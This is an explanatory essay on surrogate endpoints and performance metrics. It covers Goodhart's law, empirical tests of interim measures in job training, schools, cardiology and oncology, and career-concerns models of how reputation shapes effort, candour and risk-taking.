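Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for surrogates. A valid test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This essentially requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the forecast.

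The feature count fails the standard because maintenance changes the software's value without changing the count. The ticket count also fails, because replacing one unit of feature work with one of maintenance raises value by 2 but leaves the count unchanged. In practice, almost every metric fails to some degree. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic, and the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* considers it important as a concept but of limited use.

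One response is to combine several imperfect surrogates. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2019) does this with two data sets. One comes from an experiment and records who was treated and their early results, but not the final outcome. The other records early results and final outcomes, but not who was treated. The method uses the second set to predict the final outcome from early results, applies that prediction to everyone in the experiment, and compares the treated with the untreated. In the simplest case, it multiplies each early effect by its link to the final outcome and adds the results. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, and the records link each maths point to a 0.5 percentage-point increase in high-school graduation and each reading point to a 1 percentage-point increase, the estimated effect on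 graduation is 4 percentage points.

The method needs random assignment or something close to it, and it needs Prentice's criterion to hold for the early results taken together. It also needs what Athey and colleagues call comparability, meaning that the same early results predict the same outcome in both sets of data. Without final outcomes from the experiment, nobody can test these assumptions.

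Athey and colleagues had final outcomes for GAIN, a Californian job-assistance programme for welfare recipients, so they could withhold them and check the index's estimate against them. They fitted the index on three sites and applied it to a fourth, Riverside. Using six quarters of early results, the index estimated the effect on employment at 6.1 percentage points; the true average over nine years was 6.4. If they had assumed that the early effect would last, they would have estimated 11.7. The index did well even though the data were inconsistent with the comparability assumption, so luck may have helped. The estimate also depended heavily on the assumptions. Without Prentice's criterion, the same six quarters were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

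A surrogate can also be misleading about whether a treatment helps or harms. Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can make the outcome worse even though it raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate improves the outcome. They named this the surrogate paradox. The software company's bonus is an example, because it led to more features, which were valuable, but the company lost more from neglected maintenance than it gained from the features.

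Hidden common causes can have the same result. People who like an online service use it more now and stay longer, so extra use appears in the records to do more to keep them than it does. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a change to the service might then raise use and reduce the number who stay. Averages can mislead even without a hidden cause. A course might raise the test scores of nine pupils by one point each and lower a tenth pupil's score by two. If a point is worth $100 a year in later earnings to each of the nine and $1,000 a year to the tenth, the average score rises by 0.7 points and average earnings fall by $110 a year.

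No patient can be observed both treated and untreated, so different accounts of who benefited can fit the same trial data. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that weights a surrogate by how well it performs under the least favourable account. The weight shrinks towards zero when the data cannot rule out that the surrogate and the outcome move in opposite directions.

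### Why an old correlation may not survive a reward

The surrogate index relies on a stable relation between early and late results. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains that this relation must be the same for treated and untreated people, and the same in the old data as in the new. Rewarding the interim metric can easily change that relation.

Suppose software contractors differ in skill, and before any bonus a contractor of skill k does k units of each task, producing k features and a total value of 4k. Features and value are perfectly correlated, and a statistician using these records would estimate that one more feature is worth 4. The company then starts paying for features. Each extra feature is worth only 1 if the tasks do not compete, or −½ if it displaces half a unit of maintenance, as in the earlier example. Contractors will also differ in how many extra features they produce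 in response to the bonus. Even if the old records were correct and nobody falsifies anything, these differences can eliminate the correlation between features and value across contractors. In the displacement case, the correlation is zero if the differences are unrelated to skill and have eight times its variance, and negative if they have more.

This is one version of Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

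The *regressional* variant occurs when the metric is the goal plus random error, so the highest scorers are partly the luckiest. If skill and luck vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, someone who scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points more skilled than average. Choosing the top scorer still helps, but less than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to correct, by discounting the score. That advice depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect with normal errors, but if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

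In the *extremal* variant, pressure pushes the metric beyond the range where people have observed its relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. Likewise, a company that has only seen teams finish 10 to 20 tickets a month knows little about a team that finishes 80.

The *causal* variant arises when the principal's intervention breaks the link between the metric and the outcome. Scores on two tests may agree partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains the whole class in test-taking, this shared cause changes and the two scores probably agree less. Altering the marks directly breaks the link altogether.

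The *adversarial* variant involves other people's aims and covers most of what is called gaming here. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of a British bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though they treat it as doubtful history. The contractors who chased the feature bonus are another example. These agents can use any of the other mechanisms, for instance by pushing a metric into a range where it is no longer very informative.

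A principal who uses a metric only to choose among people who don't know about it faces mainly the regressional and extremal problems. Past data can help with the regressional problem. Announcing a reward adds the adversarial problem, and data from before the announcement don't show how people will respond to the reward.

### Does adding metrics help?

Adding a second metric can help a great deal. Paying on the feature count alone achieved 10 percent of the attainable surplus and paying on the ticket count alone achieved 80 percent, but using both achieves all of it. If the company pays 3 for every finished ticket and deducts 2 when the ticket is a feature, the contractor earns 1 for a feature and 3 for maintenance, which is exactly what each is worth. In general, a principal needs as many metrics as there are tasks, and no metric can be a weighted sum of the others.

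Athey and colleagues similarly argue for using several surrogates. Clicks on informative advertisements may predict purchases well, but clickbait raises clicks without interesting anyone in the product. Also measuring the time visitors spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error. By the same argument, using several tests gives some protection against teaching to one of them.

The gains depend on what the new metric adds. Another count of features, from a different database, might average out some noise but would not change the angle. Combining metrics can also amplify noise. If the ticket and feature counts had independent errors of equal variance, pay under the scheme above would have 13 times that variance per unit of effort measured. A contractor who loses 2 for each feature also has a reason to label features as maintenance.

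Adding metrics moves the gap without closing it if a valuable task affects none of them. Suppose the software also needs security work worth 2 a unit, so that f = (1, 3, 2), and neither count measures it. The best scheme then reaches 10/14, or 71 percent, of the attainable surplus. If security competes with the other two tasks for the contractor's effort, better pay for maintenance will draw effort from security as well as from features.

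Companies that run online experiments often use a single metric to decide whether a change to a product has succeeded. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes this metric, the "overall evaluation criterion", which is often built from several surrogates. An index of ten measures is less distorted than one of them if the weights are right, but it still has its own g, and a team that knows the weights can look for the easiest way to raise the total. To check whether the old weights still hold, the company has to follow some of its experiments through to the final outcome. Athey and colleagues could do this in Riverside only because someone had kept nine years of records.

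## Do interim metrics predict final outcomes in practice?

Researchers have checked early measures against later outcomes in job training, education and medicine. A fair test must compare the metric with the agent's effect on the outcome, so a useful measure of a training course would be higher where the course did more good.

### Job training

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, ran this test on JTPA, using the experiment at 16 of its centres. Applicants rejected by lottery stayed out of the programme for 18 months. Because such an experiment can estimate effects only for groups, the researchers sorted adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by race, age, schooling, marital status, time since their last job, receipt of welfare or food stamps, and training centre. For each subgroup, they estimated the programme's effect and calculated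 the average score on the measures the government used to judge centres. If those measures predicted the programme's effects well, subgroups with high scores would also show large effects.

The four measures were hourly wage and employment at exit, and weekly earnings and employment 13 weeks later. The researchers compared each with the effects on earnings and on months in work, over 18 and 30 months, for women and men separately. The relation was negative in 20 of the 32 comparisons.

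| Measure | Women: negative relations | Women: most variation explained | Men: negative relations | Men: most variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit | 4 of 4 | 12% | 2 of 4 | 3% |
| Employed at exit | 4 of 4 | 2% | 1 of 4 | 8% |
| Weekly earnings at 13 weeks | 4 of 4 | 3% | 2 of 4 | 2% |
| Employed at 13 weeks | 3 of 4 | 7% | 0 of 4 | 8% |

Women's average hourly wage at exit had the closest fit in the table, at 12 percent, but the relationship was negative. Each extra dollar in a subgroup's average wage went with an earnings gain about $578 smaller over the next 18 months.

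Employment was a better guide for men. A male subgroup whose employment rate at 13 weeks was 10 percentage points higher gained about $1,870 more over 30 months. Three of the eight employment results for men were positive and statistically significant at the 10 percent level, and a fourth was significant but negative. That threshold is lenient, since one in ten unrelated pairs would pass it by chance.

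The low percentages partly reflect the experiment's rough estimates for subgroups. For women who had finished exactly twelve years of school, for example, the estimated gain over 18 months was $460, with a standard error of $470. Noise of that size would hide much of even a close relation. But it would not tend to turn a positive relation negative, so the signs deserve more attention than the fit, although most of them are individually uncertain too. The data do count against the strong positive relation on which the government's system relied.

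Waiting a little longer to measure did not clearly improve prediction. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004) recounts that in 1988 the Department of Labor added measures taken 13 weeks after participants left a program, and in 1990 it dropped the measures taken at exit. In the experimental data, the later measure explained less than the matching earlier one in 10 of 16 comparisons and more in the other six.

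Heckman and colleagues found six other studies that had made the same kind of comparison, and four had similar results. In one of the four, Burghardt and Schochet studied Job Corps, a training programme for young people. They compared centres that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running with centres that had ranked in the bottom third all three years. The top centres did not have systematically larger effects on their trainees.

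The other two studies had mixed results. Friedlander found that early employment predicted earnings gains in most of the welfare-to-work programmes he examined, but didn't predict welfare savings. The most favourable study, by Zornitsky and colleagues, covered a programme that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Every early measure was correlated with earnings gains in the expected direction, and the correlations for the employment and earnings measures were statistically significant or nearly so.

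The JTPA study acknowledges several limits. The 16 centres had volunteered, although on average they looked much like the others. The subgroups contain only people whom the centres had accepted, and at one site, Corpus Christi, about two thirds of applicants were not accepted. The study also can't show whether the standards made staff work harder. If extra effort had raised every trainee's earnings by $100, every subgroup's effect would have risen by $100 and the relation between scores and effects would have stayed the same. So although the measures were a poor guide to whom to train, judging centres on them might still have been worthwhile.

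### Metrics that never worked and metrics that stopped working

The experiment took place while the standards were in force, which leaves two explanations for the weak relation. Employment at exit may never have indicated a useful course, or it may have done so until centres found other ways to raise it. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, warn of the second possibility, that a measure may lose its connection with a programme's real value after it is introduced, as officials try every way of raising it, including ways that do nothing for trainees.

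One of the older studies suggests that job placement was a bad metric before staff had much reason to game it. Gay and Borus examined people who entered four training programmes between December 1968 and June 1970. According to Barnow and Smith, performance management in American training programmes began later in the 1970s. Nobody yet gave awards for job placements, so staff had much less reason to manipulate them, but employment in the quarter after the course still failed to predict who had gained. Gay and Borus used a matched comparison group, which provides weaker evidence than a randomly assigned one.

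Courty and Marschke's before-and-after comparison found that the link between measure and goal weakened once the measure was introduced. The link could also have been weak to begin with in the same programme.

Comparing correlations can also miss the damage. Heckman and colleagues give a made-up example with two groups of trainees and two services:

| Service | Group A: true gain | Group A: score | Group B: true gain | Group B: score |
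|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom training | 100 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Help with job search | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Staff who care about true gains send group A to the classroom and group B to job search, but staff who care about the score send everybody to job search, so each member of group A gains 60 less. Everyone now has the same gain and the same score, so the earlier negative relation between the two disappears. The correlation looks slightly better even though the metric has done harm by changing the service.

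A principal whose metric never predicted the outcome needs another metric. If the metric predicted the outcome well until it was tied to a reward, the principal may be able to keep using it for information and attach less money to it.

### Schools and universities

The most encouraging evidence comes from schools. Researchers estimate a teacher's "value added" from how far pupils' test scores exceed what their earlier scores and backgrounds would predict. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked school district records to tax records for more than a million children. Children who had teachers with high value added were more likely to go to college, earned more as adults, and were less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 percent with an average one would raise a class's lifetime income by about $250,000 in present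 value. However, the link between value added and these outcomes might not hold if teachers' own pay came to depend on value added.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) reports a less encouraging result for university calculus, using data on 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The Academy allows an unusually clean comparison of professors because it assigns students to them at random in core courses, and all sections of a course follow the same syllabus and sit the same exams. Maths professors mark those exams together, each taking one question for every student, so a lenient marker can't favour their own class. Everyone who takes introductory calculus must then take later courses that build on it, even if they plan to study history.

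A professor one standard deviation better raised students' marks in introductory calculus by about 5 percent of a standard deviation, and professors' effects on marks in later courses varied by about as much. But professors who did well on the first measure tended to do poorly on the second. When Carrell and West ranked them on both, the correlation between the rankings was −0.68. The professor who ranked last for later courses was seventh best for introductory calculus marks and sixth best in student evaluations. Students of professors with more than three years' experience did worse in introductory calculus but better in later courses.

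Carrell and West found no sign that good current marks predicted good later ones. Their own conclusion, that professors who excel at raising current marks harm their students' later work, is stronger than their estimates support. The −0.68 correlation compares rankings of professors' estimated effects on current and later marks, and those estimates are uncertain. Their statistical model also estimates directly how the two effects vary together, and those figures imply a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error that includes zero and strongly positive values.

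Simple noise in the first measure can't explain this either. Professors whose students scored well in the introductory course also tended to have high-scoring students when they taught a follow-on course. These professors were consistently good at something that raised scores on the exam at the end of their own course. All the professors saw that exam in advance. Carrell and West speculate that the less experienced ones may have kept closely to what it tested while the others taught more broadly.

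Value added predicted earnings twenty years later but not marks in the next course, perhaps partly because those marks are an interim metric too. Studies of help given to children often find benefits in adulthood after the gains in test scores have faded, and Carrell and West did not follow the Academy's students into their careers. The subjects also differ. A child who learns to read well uses that skill in later lessons, whereas a student can pass a calculus exam using techniques that an engineering course doesn't require.

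*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens when a school's survival depends on test scores, which neither of the studies above shows. Texas began high-stakes testing in 1993 and rated its high schools largely by the share of tenth-graders who passed exams in maths, reading and writing. A school's rating depended on its worst result for any subject and any sizeable group of students. Schools with the lowest rating, Low-Performing, faced an evaluation that could lead to layoffs or closure. The pass rate needed to avoid this rating rose from 25 percent in 1995 to 50 percent in 2000, so a school could be safe one year and in danger the next. The study compared year groups within the same school that had faced different amounts of pressure, and followed them to age 25.

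In schools at risk of the lowest rating, students did better in the maths exam and took more maths courses. They were later more likely to finish a four-year degree, and at 25 they earned about 1 percent more, roughly the gain they would have had from a teacher one standard deviation better. Nearly all of the benefit went to students who had started with low scores.

In schools close to a high rating, called Recognized, the pressure did not raise scores, and low-scoring students ended up with less education and markedly lower earnings. Deming and colleagues present evidence, which they call strong but suggestive, that these schools had classified low-scoring students as needing special education so that their scores would not count toward the rating.

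Both kinds of school gave the same exam, but the easiest way to improve the rating presumably differed. A school with hundreds of failing students could hardly reclassify them all, so it had to teach them some maths. A school that was a few students short of Recognized could get there by reclassifying a few.

The statewide pass rate on the eighth-grade maths exam rose from about 58 percent to 91 percent in six years, but some studies found that scores on similar tests without consequences rose only slightly or not at all. Employers could therefore probably infer less from a pass at the end of the decade than at the start. Deming and colleagues can't test this because they compare schools within the system, which cancels out any effect the system had on all of them.

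### Hearts and tumours

In medicine, an early measure can be badly wrong even when no one games it. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, such as encainide and flecainide, in the hope of preventing deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that the drug suppressed their extra beats.

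*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported the results for those two drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had improved the interim metric in essentially every patient but more than doubled the death rate.

Extra heartbeats did indicate that a person was at risk, as had long been observed. But they were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs could also cause fatal heart rhythms. The treatment therefore affected the outcome in a way that the surrogate did not capture, which Prentice's criterion is meant to rule out.

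Cancer drug trials raise the same problem on a much larger scale. They often measure whether tumours shrink, or how long patients go before the disease gets worse, because survival takes longer to observe. In *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (2015), Prasad, Kim and colleagues collected 65 published correlations between a treatment's effect on such a measure and its effect on survival. They classed about half as weak and just under a quarter as strong. These correlations compare trials, much as the earlier test compared 43 subgroups, and their strength varied with the type of cancer and the measure.

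The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug early on interim evidence, on condition that the company runs further trials to confirm the benefit. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 such approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 20 had led to a demonstrated improvement in survival or quality of life, and the agency had converted 29 to regular approval. Some of the other drugs may work. A few trials were still running, and patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their tumour grows, which makes any gain in survival harder to see. But doctors had been prescribing these drugs for years without knowing whether they helped patients live longer or better.

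Waiting for survival data can discourage companies from researching drugs that need long trials. A company usually files its patent before trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of patent-protected sales. Trials take longest for early-stage cancers because those patients live longest. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) found that private companies put less research into early-stage cancers than into late-stage ones, and that publicly funded research showed less of this tilt. Blood cancers were an exception that supports the explanation. Regulators had long accepted early measures based on blood and bone marrow for these cancers, and companies invested more in them than patients' survival times would suggest. The paper roughly estimates that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost a total of about 890,000 years of life because of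 the missing research.

A surrogate that is right often enough can thus do more good than a perfect measure that takes so long that no one will invest. The estimate assumes that the surrogate is reasonable, though, and CAST shows that a plausible surrogate can be badly misleading.

### What the better predictors have in common

Measuring somewhat later improves prediction less than one might expect. In the programme for home health aides, employment three months after the course was a better predictor than employment on the last day, but waiting until six months added little. Friedlander's longer-term measures predicted little better than his short-term ones, and sometimes worse. All of these delays are short compared with a working life.

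It matters more whether the metric allows for what would have happened anyway. A teacher's value added takes account of where the pupils started, but a placement rate doesn't take account of where the trainees started. The JTPA legislation called for measuring gains in employment and earnings. Barnow and Smith explain that the Department of Labor treated a job afterwards as a gain because it wrongly believed that almost all trainees were out of work when they enrolled. In the Gay and Borus study, changes from before the course to after it were much better predictors than employment afterwards, though still not consistently good ones. Such changes can overstate the course's effect, because people tend to enrol just after their earnings have dropped, and some would have recovered without help.

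Adjusting for differences in starting point is not enough to make an interim metric predict the final outcome. The Air Force Academy used random assignment, which handles those differences about as well as any method could, yet marks in calculus still failed to predict marks in later courses.

The remaining difference is how many things can change either the metric or the outcome without changing the other. The course for home health aides gave similar people similar training for one job that employers wanted to fill. It probably led few of them on to further study, so the job itself was nearly the whole benefit. JTPA offered classroom courses, subsidised work and help with job search to very different people, and two trainees with the same wage at exit might have gained very different amounts. In CAST, the drugs affected survival in a second way, which could not be detected by counting extra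 beats.

These routes depend on the agent's situation as well as the metric, so a principal can't permanently establish that a metric is sound. The Texas exam predicted students' later earnings fairly well in schools that had to teach in order to pass, but it was misleading in schools that could reach the next rating by reclassifying their weakest students.

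## What happens when reputation, not pay, depends on visible results?

A contractor on a flat fee earns nothing extra for shipping features this year, but the next client will look at the feature count before offering a fee. Economists use the term "career concerns" for this wish to appear capable now because future pay or position depends on it. It matters most where formal bonus schemes are crude. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole point out in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (1999) that government officials, for example, work largely for re-election, promotion or a later job in the private sector.

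Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that firms don't need bonus contracts to make managers work if the managers know that the labour market will judge them on their record. Holmström modelled this idea in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999, first appeared in 1982) and found that it holds only under narrow conditions.

### Working to look able

In Holmström's model, a manager's output in year t is

yₜ = η + aₜ + εₜ

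where η is ability, aₜ is effort and εₜ is luck. Nobody knows η at the start, including the manager. Employers compete for the manager and pay in advance, so the wage equals the output they expect: their current estimate of ability, mₜ, plus the effort they think the manager will make, aₜ*. There is no bonus. If everyone already knew the manager's ability, nothing that happened this year could change next year's wage, and the manager would do no work.

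At the end of the year, employers subtract the expected effort from output. This leaves zₜ = yₜ − aₜ*, which they read as ability plus luck. They then average it with their old estimate, giving each a weight according to its precision (one divided by its variance). If hₜ is the precision of the old estimate and h_ε is that of one year's output, the new estimate is

mₜ₊₁ = (hₜmₜ + h_ε zₜ) / (hₜ + h_ε)

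and its precision is hₜ + h_ε. One more unit of effort than employers expect therefore raises next year's estimate, and next year's wage, by h_ε/(hₜ + h_ε). It raises the wage k years later by h_ε/(hₜ + k·h_ε), a smaller amount because other years' results have diluted it. The manager adds up these future gains, discounts them, and works until one more unit of effort would cost as much as it brings in.

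Take a career of three years in which the first estimate of ability is as precise as one year's output. Let a wage next year be worth 0.9 of the same wage today, and let effort cost a²/2, so that the marginal cost of effort is a. Then

a₁ = 0.9 × ½ + 0.9² × ⅓ = 0.72

a₂ = 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.30

a₃ = 0

The efficient level of effort is 1 every year, because a unit of effort always produces a unit of output. At that level, the manager's work would create a surplus (output minus the cost of effort) of 0.5 a year. It actually creates 0.46 in the first year, 0.26 in the second and nothing in the third, because in the last year there is no future employer to impress.

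Managers work harder early on when their careers are longer. Extending the career from three years to five raises first-year effort to 1.03, and an endless career raises it to 1.56. As a result, young managers work too hard, while older ones make little effort.

These figures use the correction in Heinsalu's (2018) *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*. Holmström's printed formula starts adding up the gains one year early, as if effort could raise a wage that the employer has already paid. In the example, the printed formula would give effort of 1.72, 0.80 and 0.33. The correction does not change Holmström's qualitative conclusions.

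### Why nobody is fooled and nobody can stop

Employers in this model anticipate the manager's extra effort. If their first estimate of ability is 10, they expect an output of 10.72 and subtract 0.72 for effort. On average, they conclude that ability is 10, so the extra effort does not improve the manager's reputation.

Yet a manager who stopped making an effort would be worse off. Output would average 10, and employers would still subtract 0.72 for expected effort, leaving 9.28, and lower their estimate to 9.64. The wage would fall by 0.36 in the second year and 0.24 in the third, a loss worth 0.52 today, while the manager would have saved 0.26 in effort. Employers also could not keep expecting no effort, because a manager would then gain by working.

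Economists call this signal jamming. The agent takes a hidden action to shift what observers see, even though observers expect it and allow for it. The hidden action in the example is useful work, but the same logic applies to useless actions, such as rehearsing for an inspection or pulling sales forward from next year. Holmström compares it to a theory of schooling in which lessons teach nothing of value, but students still study hard for grades and all that effort is wasted. A principal who fully understands this behavior can correct the estimate but can't make the agent stop.

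### The case in which Fama is right

Effort fades in the three-year example partly because employers learn the manager's ability. Holmström then lets ability change a little every year, so old results go out of date and employers always have something to learn. Eventually the precision of their estimate levels off, and each year they give a constant weight μ to the old estimate and 1 − μ to the new result.

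An extra unit of effort now raises next year's estimate by 1 − μ. A fraction μ of that gain survives into the following year, μ² into the year after, and so on. With a discount factor β, the total return to effort is

β(1 − μ)(1 + βμ + β²μ² + …) = β(1 − μ) / (1 − βμ)

If β is 1, this equals 1, the efficient return. Fama's conclusion then holds however slowly ability changes, because slower change makes the gain in any one year smaller but longer-lasting. With discounting, slower change reduces effort. At a discount factor of 0.9, effort is 0.82 if the yearly change in ability has half the variance of luck (μ = ½), and 0.47 if it has a ninetieth (μ = 0.9).

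So Fama is right about a manager who is endlessly patient, doesn't mind risk, never retires and has an ability that keeps changing. (Heinsalu observes that a lifetime sum without discounting is infinite, so "the best effort" needs a special definition.) Output must also be a plain sum of ability and effort. Holmström shows that the result fails if, for example, employers give the largest jobs to the managers who seem most able. A better reputation then raises pay by more than effort raises output, and managers work too hard.

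### Which kinds of work build a reputation

Most agents have several tasks, and reputation may depend on some more than others. Dewatripont and colleagues derived a general condition for how much of each an agent will do:

cov(θ, f̂ₐ/f̂) = cₐ

Here θ is talent and cₐ is the marginal cost of one kind of effort. The density f̂ describes how likely each set of visible results is, and f̂ₐ is how that likelihood changes as the agent puts in more of this effort. The covariance is large when the effort raises the likelihood of results that talented people tend to get. The agent gains no reputation from effort that changes nothing visible or changes only results unrelated to talent.

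Suppose the software contractor's future clients see the feature count and hear a vague opinion of the maintenance from other programmers. Both signals equal ability plus effort plus noise. The clients' initial estimate of ability has a precision of 1, the feature count 4 and the opinion 1, so clients give the count a weight of 4/6 and the opinion a weight of 1/6. If there is one more contract to win, the discount factor is 0.9 and the two tasks don't compete for effort, the contractor does 0.60 units of features and 0.15 of maintenance. If clients hear nothing about maintenance, the contractor does none, and feature effort rises to 0.72 because the count is now the only evidence.

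Future clients weight each result by how well it reveals ability, regardless of how much the work is worth. This would be true even if maintenance were worth three times as much as features, as in the earlier examples.

Reputation can also reward work that no contract can. A hospital can pay a physician per patient treated but could hardly prove in court that the care was good, whereas other physicians often know. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2004), in *Career Concerns, Monetary Incentives and Job Design*, studied this case. They found that a career reward for quality raises welfare until it equals what quality is worth, and lowers welfare beyond that. When the physician does some of both tasks, the best bonus for quantity is

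bonus = f − κₐ + γ(κ_b − g)

where f and g are the values of quantity and quality, κₐ and κ_b are the career rewards for each, and γ is how strongly the tasks compete. If both values are 1, both career rewards are 0.5 and γ is ½, the bonus should be only 0.25. For a physician about to retire it should be 1, and the physician will then neglect quality altogether.

Vague or numerous goals weaken career concerns. If an observer judges an official on one result that is as precise as the prior estimate, that result gets a weight of ½. With two such results, each gets ⅓, so effort on either task is rewarded less. When outsiders also don't know which goals a public agency is pursuing, a poor result may mean that the official was working on something else. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, call these fuzzy missions and conclude that they make a lack of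 focus even more damaging. Bar-Isaac and Hörner, in *Specialized Careers*, similarly find that specialising in one task commits an agent to working harder at it.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* finds that American federal agencies that run more programmes perform worse. It attributes much of this to conflict, as when an agency must both support and restrain the same industry and its staff don't know which comes first. Such conflict confuses staff as well as observers, so the finding supports the advice about clear missions more than it supports the theory behind that advice.

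Clearer information does not always increase effort. Dewatripont and colleagues give the example of a student whose talent is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, and who can add 1 to the grade by working. The effort is worthwhile only if it raises the student's expected reputation by more than ½. If employers see exact grades and expect no work, working helps only when talent is 0, where it makes the student look like a 1. The expected gain is ⅓, so the student doesn't work. If employers see only whether the grade reached 1, working guarantees a pass and a reputation of 2, while shirking gives 4/3 on average. The gain is now ⅔, so the student works. This result depends on the uneven spread of talent. With smoother distributions, such as the normal, full grades motivate more than a pass mark.

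### What delay does to a reputation

Career concerns give less incentive for work whose results appear late, even when those results eventually become visible and everyone knows who was responsible. Suppose a contractor works for six years, and each year's feature work is visible by the end of that year. First-year maintenance becomes visible only at the end of the fifth year, but it then reveals ability as precisely as a year's features do. With the equal precisions and discount factor of the three-year example, an extra unit of first-year effort on features raises the fee in all five later years, for a total present value of 1.12. An extra unit on maintenance raises only the last year's fee, by one seventh, for a present value of 0.08.

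Features therefore bring the contractor about 13 times the reputational reward of maintenance. The reward for maintenance comes late, so the contractor discounts it and has only one year left to enjoy it. Clients have also seen five years of feature counts by then, so one more piece of evidence hardly changes their minds. A contractor who retires after five years, or whose name has dropped out of the project's records, gets no reward for the maintenance.

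### Judging the decision before its consequences

When the outcome is years away, a principal may judge the agent's decisions instead. A health minister's reform, for example, is public the day it passes, but its effects take years to appear. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that watching decisions can make them worse.

Prat's example has two kinds of expert and two possible decisions. To illustrate, suppose a client asks an adviser whether to rebuild a software system or leave it alone. Half of all systems need rebuilding, and half of all advisers are good. A good adviser always recognises a system that needs rebuilding but can only guess about a sound one, while a poor adviser guesses about both. Advisers don't know which kind they are, and each wants to maximise the client's estimate of the chance that they are good.

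If the client learns only whether the advice was right, the chance that the adviser is good becomes 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. (Prat prints 2/5 for the failure, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and the argument doesn't change.) The adviser does best by being right as often as possible, and honest advice is right 5/8 of the time.

Now let the client see the advice as well. If advisers were honest, the client would put these chances on the adviser being good:

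| Advice | The system needed rebuilding | The system was sound |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 1/2 |

Advising a rebuild is never worse for an adviser's reputation and is sometimes much better. All advisers therefore recommend rebuilding, even those who privately think the system is sound. The client gets advice that is right half the time and learns nothing about the adviser.

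This happens because one opinion is much better evidence of talent than the other. If a good adviser mistakes a sound system for a bad one at most a quarter of the time, advice stays honest, and the client does better by seeing everything.

Delay can remove that protection. Suppose a good adviser makes this mistake one time in five, and consider an adviser who privately thinks the system is sound. If the client will know the truth before hiring again, honest advice brings an expected reputation of 0.44 and recommending a rebuild brings 0.39, so the adviser is honest. If the client will know only what the adviser recommended, honest advice still brings 0.44 but recommending a rebuild brings 0.55, so the adviser, who no longer fears being proved wrong, recommends a rebuild.

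Prat concludes that principals should avoid revealing a decision before its consequences are visible, and notes that even countries with strong freedom-of-information laws keep working papers secret while a decision is pending. He also cites a 1992 study of American funds by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, which indicated that pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though their managers faced closer questioning. Companies with pension funds ask managers in detail about their strategies, while buyers of mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two kinds of fund differ in other ways that could explain the result.

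### Caution and herding

Career concerns also affect which risks people take. Holmström considers a manager who may propose an investment whose success or failure would be evidence of the manager's talent. On average, the manager's reputation after the investment is the same as before, since employers can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. Proposing the investment therefore adds risk to the manager's future pay without raising its average. A manager who dislikes risk will say that nothing worthwhile turned up, and the firm can't prove otherwise.

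In a second example, even a manager who doesn't mind risk avoids good investments. A project gains or loses 1. An untalented manager succeeds half the time, and a talented one succeeds with probability s. Only the manager knows s, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The firm wants to invest whenever s is above ½. Suppose employers think the manager is equally likely to be talented or not, and they expect the manager to follow the firm's rule. A success then raises their estimate of the chance of talent to 0.60, a failure lowers it to 0.33, and not investing leaves it at 0.50. If s is 0.6, the even odds of talent give the project a 55 percent chance of success. The manager's expected reputation from investing is therefore 0.48, below the 0.50 from not investing, so the manager turns down a project the firm would want.

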